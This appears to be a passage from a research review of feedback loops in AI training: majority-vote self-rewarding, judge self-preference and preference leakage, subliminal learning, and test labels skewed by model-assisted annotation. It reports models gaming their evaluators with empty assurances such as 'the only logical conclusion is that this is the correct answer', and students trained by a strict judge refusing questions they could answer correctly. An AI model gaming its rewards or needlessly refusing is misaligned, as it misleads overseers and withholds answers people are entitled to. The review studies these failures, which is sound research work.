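Assisted labels would weaken this signal, much as sale prices that follow Zillow's estimates hide its errors. At an adoption weight of 0.7, less than a third of the overrating would show up in the retraining data. At a weight of 1, none would, and the estimated correction would also fall to zero.

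Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in a simulation where they knew the true value of every answer. With a small reward model that kept only the last 50 examples, standard training improved at first and then drifted away from the best answer, while FPO reached it. A larger reward model mostly prevented this collapse without FPO. Keeping all past examples also helped a lot, although extending the memory from 1 example to 500 did not help consistently. Collapse is therefore a risk of particular designs, and developers may be able to avoid it with more ordinary methods than FPO.

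The evidence from language models is weaker. A Llama model with a billion parameters generated eight answers to each of 500 prompts and was trained on the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the model stood in for the annotators and preferred the text it assigned a higher probability. A judge model then compared answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, FPO beat standard training 63.2% of the time when it had access to the stand-in annotator while choosing answers, and 54.6% of the time when it had to estimate the error. The second figure is the fairer comparison because standard training didn't have that access either, but it comes from a single training run, and 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties. The test also measured truthfulness, which the stand-in did not reward, so it is only indirect evidence that FPO prevented a collapse.

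### Rewarding the most common answer

The adoption weight is 1 when a model supplies its own reward and nobody reviews that reward. For mathematics problems, a common method is to sample perhaps 16 solutions to each problem and reward those that reach the most frequent final answer.

Selection is essential for narrowing a model's output, because random samples of that output preserve its proportions on average. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), the variety of a model's output stayed flat over five rounds of single-pass training on such samples. Rewarding the majority answer provably drives that answer's probability toward 1.

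Take one question, and let *p* be the probability of the model's most common answer. The reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The solution multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by *e*^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so

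new odds = *e*^(1/β) × old odds

The multiplier is greater than 1, so the most common answer becomes even more common and is rewarded again in the next round. After *k* rounds, its odds are *e*^(*k*/β) times what they were at the start. The odds grow without limit, so *p* approaches 1 whether or not the answer is right.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, which is 408, and the odds double each round. In one case, the model answers 408 in 60% of its attempts, 398 in 30% and something else in 10%. In the other case, the model answers 398 in 60% of its attempts and 408 in 30%.

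| Rounds of training | Average reward in both cases | Accuracy if 408 starts in the lead | Accuracy if 398 starts in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 11% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 6% |
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 3% |

The average reward equals the probability of the leading answer, so a developer who watched only the reward would see the same success in both cases. When 408 leads, training makes a single attempt almost as reliable as a vote over many attempts, but the vote would have been right even before training. When 398 leads, training removes knowledge that the model could have used. The chance that 16 attempts include the right answer falls from 99.7% before training to 39% after four rounds.

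He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove this convergence and show that rewards based on a model's confidence sharpen its initial preferences in a similar way. *Co-RL* (2026) proves a version for questions with two possible answers, in which a correct answer that starts below 50% keeps losing probability. The process stops after a single exact update if the penalty always refers to the original model and keeps the same strength, because that update already reaches the optimum, as *SIMIT* (2026) notes. A small sample can also slow the process by producing a different majority by chance. But with 64 samples, an answer with a probability of 60% wins more than half the votes about 93% of the time, and each win makes the next one more likely.

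### Why training on wrong votes can still help

The proof treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A model could therefore earn the full majority reward by answering "0" to every problem, an example from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Shared parameters can also help, because what a model learns from questions with correct majorities can improve its answers to the others.

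Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured this second effect in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In two of the model families they tested, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a question came from the rest of the batch, and less than 1% came from the question's own reward. In the first batch for their main model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but judging by the gradients, the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Mistakes on different questions pushed the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while the correct labels pushed in a common direction.

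The mistakes cancel only if they have no common pattern. Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of correct rewards at random, and the direction of the update did not change. When they instead flipped the same share on the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the direction was lost. Rewards from a learned reward model also gave a measurably worse direction than majority votes did. These results concern single updates. Over a full training run, correct labels still produced a better model than majority votes did.

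Early in training, a wrong vote also does limited damage, because most of the rewards can still be correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose three of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, one attempt is right, and the other 12 give 12 different wrong answers. The three matching attempts are wrongly rewarded and the right one wrongly earns nothing, but the other 12 correctly earn nothing, so 12 of the 16 rewards are correct.

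This protection disappears as the model's answers converge. The same review describes a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps while the average reward kept rising. He and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with every self-reward method they tested, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting worked over long training only for models specialized in mathematics. A general model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

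*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces such collapses to a direction of change that many problems share. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse also grew with training set size, which fits He and colleagues' finding that training on small datasets avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong.

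### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose three measures of what goes wrong when a model rewards itself:

- *Noise* is the average difference between the reward an answer receives and the reward it should have received.
- *Coupling* is 1 minus the average difference between the actual reward and the one that the model's own votes would give. It equals 1 when the model alone determines the reward.
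- *Skew* compares two kinds of error. It is the ratio of under-reward (right answers that earn too little) to over-reward (wrong answers that earn too much), minus the ratio one would expect if right and wrong answers were equally likely to receive a wrong reward. A negative skew means too much over-reward.

In the multiplication example, coupling is always 1. When 408 leads, noise is 0. When 398 leads, noise is 0.9, because the 60% of attempts that give 398 are wrongly rewarded and the 30% that give 408 are wrongly denied the reward. Pooling the two cases gives a skew of about −0.3 before training and −0.95 after four rounds. By then, almost no attempts at the second question give the right answer, so nearly all the errors are over-reward.

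To separate the three properties, Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward, and errors that depended on the model's own predictions did more harm than independent ones. Such coupling was not always harmful, since it strengthened learning when the majority was right.

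They also trained the model with ordinary majority rewards and used the answer key to repair some of the errors. Without repairs, its final accuracy was 57.6%. Repairing 10% of the over-rewards raised it to 66.6%, repairing half raised it to 83.1%, and repairing all of them raised it to 96.0%. Repairing every under-reward raised it only to 74.8%. Part of the difference arises because over-rewards outnumber under-rewards, since a wrong majority always has more votes than the right answer. But over-rewards also did more harm in the controlled experiment, which held the amount of noise constant. This suggests that accepting a bad answer may do more harm in a labelling project than rejecting a good one.

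The arithmetic results also show the loss of alternatives that the worked example predicts. Training with majority rewards raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 41.5% to 57.4%, but lowered the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 89.2% to 60.2%, only 2.8 percentage points above the accuracy of a single attempt.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues have several models set the reward together. By default, they start with two copies of the same model and train them on different questions so that the copies diverge. The copies pool their answers and vote. When confidence in the pooled vote is high, the reward depends mostly on matching the majority. When it is low, minority answers get partial credit, and the method trains on fewer of the majority's answers. At the end, the developer merges the copies into one model.

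On six sets of competition mathematics problems, the merged model averaged 37.5%, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model, 35.3% for the best self-rewarding baseline, and 38.9% for a model trained on verified answers. The merged model was thus 2.2 percentage points above the best baseline and 1.4 below verified training, which Tan and colleagues report as relative differences of 6.2% and 3.6%. Another baseline, in which a model judged its own answers directly, averaged 13.4%, far below the untrained model.

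The gap between the ensemble and training on verified answers was much larger on the arithmetic problems, where an ensemble of four reached 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best baseline and 93.2% with verified answers. The copies are identical at first, so they start with the same errors. Training them on different questions can make their later errors diverge, but a wrong answer that the original model strongly preferred may well win the pooled vote too.

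### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

A model can also reward itself by evaluating answers instead of counting votes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solve grade-school mathematics problems. The same model then read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy achieved by training with the answer key.

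When Rentschler and Roberts kept training the model, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or adding empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They attribute this to an *acquiescence bias* in the evaluator, a tendency to agree with whatever it reads. Averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three other models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, evidently because some formulas worked on most of the evaluators.

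*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar effect in models that answered with little reasoning. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but only 20% were correct. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the false answers, even though all three had to agree. Training directly against the panel did not solve the problem either.

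Known answers worked better in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. For a fraction of the prompts, the evaluator saw the correct answer before judging whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when 10% of prompts had known answers, and declined slightly but did not collapse when only 1% did.

To explain why 1% is enough, Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm may also contribute, because it heavily penalizes a solution when the evaluator is confident in "No". Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% when the evaluator has no answer key. That adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator has the key and gives a wrong solution a 0.01% probability of "Yes", the reward is about −9. When one prompt in a hundred has a key, this penalty roughly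 cancels the gain on all the others.

A project with a different reward may need more known answers, or may need to choose them carefully. *Checking the Checkers* describes a majority-voting experiment in which known answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. Rentschler and Roberts tested known answers only on grade-school mathematics, where the answer key is nearly always right. Known preferences would be harder to use this way, because another person might reasonably have chosen the other answer.

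### The theory of why self-rewarding works

The case for self-rewarding is stronger than these collapses suggest. Meta-evaluation nearly matched training on the answer key before failing, and a developer with a small labelled test set could have stopped training at the peak. Zhang, Yao and colleagues rewarded solutions whose intermediate steps consistently pointed to their final answer. On a mathematics benchmark, one small model trained this way scored 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for a leading method that used correct labels. Another model scored 68.2%, slightly higher than with any of the label-based methods they tested.

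*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. In their setup, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. The ideal update raises every probability to the same power greater than 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If that power is 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%, and a second update raises the most likely answer to 94%.

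A single round of self-rewarding training can provably fail if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers. With repeated rounds, the starting model's influence fades exponentially, and the remaining failure rate falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples per round. The proof assumes that the model class can represent the ideal update. It also assumes that, for every prompt and in every round, the leading answer's probability is at least some minimum *c* and exceeds the runner-up's by at least a fixed factor.

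The minimum *c* limits how much the theorem explains. The bound on the failure rate is proportional to the sum of two terms. One is 1/√*c*, which stays fixed, and the other depends on the starting model and shrinks as the process repeats. The minimum *c* also applies to the starting model, so the second term can't be larger than the first, and repeating the process can at most halve the bound. The fixed term can also be very large for long answers. If the model gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

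In this theory, a model succeeds when it gives a high probability to its own leading answer. A model that answers 398 in 96% of its attempts at 17 × 24 would count as a success, even though the correct answer is 408. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds make the model more internally consistent rather than fit it to an outside preference.

Whether self-training improves accuracy therefore depends mostly on how often the leading answer is right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions like those in the worked example, and the right answer leads on 70 of them. At first, a single attempt is right 51% of the time (60% on the 70 questions and 30% on the other 30). If the questions don't affect one another, training raises overall accuracy to close to 70%, but accuracy on the other 30 questions falls from 30% to almost zero. With no human judgment in the loop, the model can correct its answers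 to those questions only through what it learns on other questions.

Much of the change from self-training may be in a model's confidence rather than its knowledge. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, self-training barely changed accuracy but made models steadily more overconfident. Rescaling the models' probabilities, which requires no labels, could reverse most of this change. But rescaling can't correct a wrong answer that a model already ranks first, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

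Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to work when a model's mistakes are sparse and specific to individual questions, and to fail when the same misconception affects many questions. Arithmetic slips are often isolated mistakes, but a preference for long answers skews labels in the same direction across unrelated topics, so adding more questions to the batch won't cancel it.

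## Why judges score related models higher

Suppose a developer has a large model answer thousands of questions, including the one about dense bread, and trains a small model on the answers. The large model tends to list nine causes, so the small model learns to write lists too. The developer then uses the large model to judge the small model against a rival. If the large model scores answers like its own higher, it will also favor the small model's lists, even though it has never judged that model's answers.

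Many judge models tend to score their own answers higher than equally good answers from other models, which is called *self-preference*. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how this extends to *students*, models trained on another model's output. They call it *preference leakage* when a judge overrates a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. Two models are related if they are the same model, belong to the same family, or one is derived from the other.

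### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of both models without instruction training, because that training might already have included other models' output. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions, with an adjustment for answer length).

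The *leakage score* compares two students and the two judges that wrote their training data. Let *W₁* be the first student's win rate according to its own judge and *A₁* its average win rate over both judges, and define *W₂* and *A₂* in the same way for the second student. Then

leakage score = ½ × [(*W₁* − *A₁*)/*A₁* + (*W₂* − *A₂*)/*A₂*]

For example, the Mistral student of GPT-4o competed against the Mistral student of Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini as judge. Its win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so its win rate with Gemini as judge is 16.9% above its average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score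 is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 points here. The winner also depended on the judge, since each student won most of the comparisons judged by the model it was trained from.

The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Data generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
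|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. When the researchers reworded the judging instructions, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

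### The pairs with no measurable leakage

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each judged student models trained on their own answers, but their leakage scores did not differ significantly from zero. So this training alone isn't enough to produce a measurable effect.

One explanation is that the two judges have similar tastes. If both like lists, each will favour the other's list-writing student as much as its own, and the score, which depends only on differences between judges, will be zero. Both could still rate lists higher than people do, and replacing one judge with the other would not expose this shared error.

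Another explanation is that Llama has a less distinctive style to pass on. The leakage score can't show this directly, because it would also be 18.4% in the example if GPT-4o agreed perfectly with people and only Gemini was biased. Li and colleagues therefore had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Compared with the annotators, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. That fits the high scores of the pairs that include Gemini, but 100 questions is a small sample. Similar taste can't fully explain the scores either, because GPT-4o and Claude differ by 10–12% although neither differs measurably from Llama.

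### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Adding another model between the judge and the student made little difference to the leakage score. Li and colleagues had the Mistral students write answers and trained new copies of Mistral on them. The new copies had a leakage score of 19.3% when the prompts were the same as in the first round and 22.3% when they were new, compared with 23.6% for the original students. A developer who checks only which model directly wrote the training data could miss the connection between the judge and the student.

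Belonging to the same model family mattered less. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, but they were also weaker, which may have made their verdicts noisier.

Li and colleagues also mixed the judge's answers with human-written text or with other models' output. The score rose with the share of the judge's answers, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The score was generally higher for smaller students. Among Llama 3 students, for example, it was 26.8% at 1 billion parameters and 23.4% at 8 billion. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as the format.

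The training method made the biggest difference. The 23.6% score comes from students that learned to imitate the judge's answers. The score was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two existing answers and the students learned from those choices by direct preference optimization. It was −2.7% when the students only saw four of the judge's answers as examples in the prompt.

The result for preference labels is the most relevant to a labelling loop, because the assisting model supplies verdicts rather than text. It suggests that training on one round of a judge's labels passes on much less of the judge's taste than training on its answers. The effect should be smaller still when annotators follow only some of the verdicts. But many projects use the same model both to write training answers and to suggest labels.

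Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for programming and writing, where a judge has more room to reward presentation.

### Style the judges couldn't identify

A judge can favour its students without being able to identify them. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its data, and the judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time. When they had to pick their own student's answer out of two, they were right between 30% and 52% of the time. But a small text classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, so the students had learned recognizable habits.

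Such habits can be very easy for a program to detect. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a simple word-count classifier identified with 99.5% accuracy which of seven systems had written a description of someone's emotions. The system's identity alone predicted the preference labels almost as well as a judge trained for the task (65.5 against 66.5 out of 100). A judge that learns from such labels could score well by learning which systems' styles are usually preferred.

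To test whether style causes the leakage, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping the meaning. Removing the original style lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the original format lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered it less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. This is the most direct evidence that inherited style inflates scores. However, having a single model rewrite all the answers makes them more alike, which would also reduce disagreements unrelated to leakage.

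Most of the simple corrections Li and colleagues tried did little or nothing to reduce GPT-4's bias toward related models. They collected human-judged pairs of answers in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4 or a relative, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 when they warned GPT-4 to be impartial and 18.7 when they paraphrased the text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias raised it to 20.7, but using separate estimates from similar held-out cases lowered it to 7.3.

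Another option is to avoid related judges. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used a panel that excluded the model families of both the student and the model that trained it. The results for GPT-4o and Llama suggest that this precaution may not be enough.

### Could the students simply be better?

The leakage score rules out the simplest version of the explanation that a judge gives its student high scores because the student's answers are good. If one student is better and both judges detect this, both give it the same high win rate and the score is zero.

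But the judges may score by different standards. If Gemini gave higher scores to thorough answers and GPT-4o to brief ones, a student trained on either model's outputs would learn the style that model scores highly. Whether that counts as bias depends on what people want, so the judges' scores need to be compared with human verdicts. The 17.8-point difference above comes from such a comparison and suggests that GPT-4 favoured related students more than people thought they deserved.

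Li and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking, which a GPT-4 model produces, with a ranking based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher in AlpacaEval than in the human ranking. This comparison adds little evidence because the difference is small and covers only three models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that answer quality can easily be mistaken for a judge's bias toward its own family. They had four model families judge one another's answers, using different models for judging and answering. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, far more than it gave other families' answers. But the other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's preference for its own family was 7.6 points. The Yi judge seemed impartial because it gave Yi's answers 49.7%,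 but the other judges gave them 42.1%, so its preference was just as large. The average preference across the four families was 6.7 points.

Adding human verdicts as a control left this effect essentially unchanged, but the control is noisy because the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled. Awuni and colleagues also found that each judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Judges may therefore partly reward text they can easily predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) casts some doubt on this, since further training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preference for predictable stories. But most of the trained judges in that study chose whichever story came first, so their choices reveal little about that preference.

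*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, which compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for the wrong answers of a similarly capable model. Because all of these answers are wrong, the judge can't be rewarding correctness. The test works only for questions with known answers, where leakage seems to matter least.

### Results from newer models

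Studies of newer judges disagree about self-preference, partly because they control for different things. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for confounding factors. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test judged by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, still found modest leniency toward the judge's own family after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers.

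In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not help much. However, like the leakage score, this comparison can't separate bias from a real difference in medical judgment.

The closest recent test of preference leakage found no consistent effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using scenarios and feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the models. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on its relative's writing, the gap between its scores and GPT's should have grown as the training set went from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. On correctness, the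 gap grew by 0.109 for one model and shrank by 0.053 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the seven measures changed as predicted in both models.

This is weak evidence against leakage in current models. A student may learn most of Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples, in which case the bias would already be present and wouldn't grow after that. DeShong and colleagues also didn't train a student on another model's data, and GPT-6.1 Sol was an imperfect control because its scores often differed from those of the other judges.

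### Traits in unrelated data

Removing style from the training data may not remove everything a student model can inherit. In *subliminal learning*, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers may then start to prefer cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most consistently when the teacher and the student derive from the same model.

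In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models to measure how much the shared origin matters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When they had the same architecture but different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

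*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. This may be compatible with the result from Tang and colleagues, who tried many training settings and looked for any students that exceeded the controls. That approach can reveal an effect too weak to show up in an average.

The signal sometimes lies largely in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one group of models, but only 5–36% in another.

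A judge's scores can pass a trait to a student that never sees the judge's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers and trained them on the scores of a judge with a favourite animal. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the student's preference moved measurably toward that animal. The shifts were tiny, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from another model family. They did not test whether the judge would then score its student higher.

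Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared judges' scores for their own students. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using a judge's verdicts as the reward. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that leakage is smallest where answers are clearly right or wrong. The form of an answer carried over to new questions much better, and a grader that rewarded long answers made the student write longer answers to them in all eight runs.

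Students also generalized a judge's rejections to other questions of the same kind. In one experiment, a strict judge rejected 11 of a student's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the student answered "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about other such capitals that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked that reply, the student gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

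The same judge would score these refusals as an improvement. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, so the correct answer scored zero, while "I don't know" scored half a point. A majority vote of five judges still rejected at least 10 of the 12 correct training answers, and the students trained on its verdicts refused nearly as many capitals.

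## Testing a model against answers it helped to write

Human labels can inflate a model's test score if the people who wrote them saw that model's suggestions, just as a biased judge model can. GPT-4's F1 score on the New York quotes rose from .47 to .79 when it was tested against such labels. These labels can also make a worse model score higher than a better one.

### How a better model can come last

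Suppose model A is wrong on 20% of a set of yes-or-no items. Annotators see its answers while writing the reference labels, and they accept 70% of the wrong ones. The reference labels are then wrong on 14% of the items, and A matches all of them. A's measured error is only 6%, because the test detects only the mistakes that annotators corrected.

Model B is wrong on only 15% of the items and did not help label them. On the 86% of items with correct labels, the test correctly counts B's mistakes, which make up 12.9% of all items. On the other 14%, it counts B's correct answers as mistakes, which adds 11.9%. B's measured error is therefore 24.8%, four times A's.

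Model C is wrong on 20% of the items, and A is also wrong on half of those. C therefore gets credit for matching half of the wrong labels and is marked wrong for answering the other half correctly. These effects cancel out, so its measured error happens to equal its true error.

All three results follow from one formula, in which *w* is the share of labels that are wrong and *s* is the share of those wrong labels that the model matches:

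measured error = true error + *w* × (1 − 2*s*)

| Model | True error | Wrong labels that the model matches (*s*) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 6% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 24.8% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The best model, B, comes last in this test. A would overtake B if annotators accepted just 15% of A's mistakes, and C would overtake B at 36%. A developer who used this test to choose the next assisting model would keep A.

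The example assumes that annotators never overturn a correct suggestion, that the mistakes they accept are a random sample of A's mistakes, and that B's errors are independent of A's. The first assumption matters little here. If annotators wrongly overturned 5% of A's correct answers, A's measured error would be 10% and B's almost 28%. The other two matter more, because annotators tend to accept plausible mistakes, and B may well make the same mistakes. If B were wrong on 40% of the mislabelled items, its measured error would fall to 17.8%, still well above A's.

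### Parsers and treebanks

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this on treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. Many treebanks are made by people correcting the output of parsers, programs that mark this structure automatically.

The annotators were five students who had already spent months building a treebank. For each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. A third corrected the Turbo parser's output, and a fourth corrected the RBG parser's. The students didn't know where the analyses they were correcting came from. They had to delete a mark on each line to approve it, which made careless approval harder.

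The scores below are the percentage of words for which the parser matched the reference on both the word it depends on and the type of relation.

| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human analysis, but each beat the other by 3 to 4 points on references made from its own output. The students changed about 11% of Turbo's analyses, whereas the independent human reference differed from Turbo's on about 18% of words. The formula for separating influence from agreement gives an adoption weight of about 0.4 for Turbo and 0.3 for RBG.

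Unlike model B in the example, each parser also scored higher against references based on its rival's output. The two parsers agreed with each other on 87% of words, more than either agreed with the human reference, so a label changed to match one parser often matched the other too. Using a third company's tool to draft the reference labels may therefore avoid favouring one model, but it can still make all of them look more accurate than they are.

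To find out whether the edited references were worse or just different, the fifth student compared them with the human reference wherever they disagreed, without knowing which was which. The students preferred the human version in 57–64% of cases. They preferred it 74–85% of the time when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 52–58% of the time when both parsers had given the answer. Mistakes peculiar to one parser thus seem to account for most of the loss in quality, while many of the answers that the parsers shared were reasonable alternatives.

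An influential 1993 study had reached the opposite conclusion about part-of-speech tags, which mark words as nouns, verbs and so on. Annotators for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences, agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. But some of the extra agreement could come from starting with the same tags. Berzak and colleagues had students analyse Penn Treebank sentences independently, with a separate reviewer for each version, and found 95.65% agreement. Tagging programs had scored over 97% on that treebank for more than a decade. The programs may have learned its conventions better than the students did, or its labels may have been unusually close to such programs' output.

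### Translations that began as machine drafts

Translation companies often have people correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. The results, called *post-edits*, can serve as training data and as references for testing. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied what happens when a company replaces the machine that wrote the drafts. They wanted to improve a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, using 24,220 Hindi post-edits of drafts from an older system at Amazon.

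The editors made about four edits for every ten words of the old system's drafts, but the post-edits were still closer to those drafts than to the new model's translations, which were about five edits per ten words away. Scoring both systems by their distance from the post-edits would therefore rank the old one first, although Dhaipule and colleagues describe such post-edits as typically worse than the new model's output on most aspects of quality. The distances don't show how much the drafts influenced the editors, because nobody translated the same text from scratch. Independent translations might also have been closer to the old system's.

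The researchers then trained the new model in several ways and scored each version with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. They also had a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check the translations for seven kinds of problem without using the post-edits.

| Version of the new model | BLEU against post-edits | Change in translations passing all seven checks |
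|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 37.4 | – |
| Trained to imitate post-edits | 45.8 | +1.8 points |
| Trained with BAPO-Down | 41.0 | +7.4 points |
| Trained with StalePO | 36.4 | +14.9 points |

StalePO, the researchers' own method, learns from the difference between a draft and its post-edit without learning to copy either. It had the best results on the quality checks and the worst BLEU score. Professional translators confirmed the improvement, finding a gain of 13.8 points on a sample of 2,000 translations. But the BLEU ranking wasn't a complete reversal of the quality ranking, because BAPO-Down, a version of the method with one component removed, improved on both measures.

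Much of the conflict is about style. Amazon's style guide called for everyday words, such as a Hindi spelling of "enter", where the post-edits used a formal equivalent. StalePO also lowered the pass rate for accuracy, by 5.4 points according to the judge and 3.5 according to the translators, so a company that cared more about accuracy than style might not choose it.

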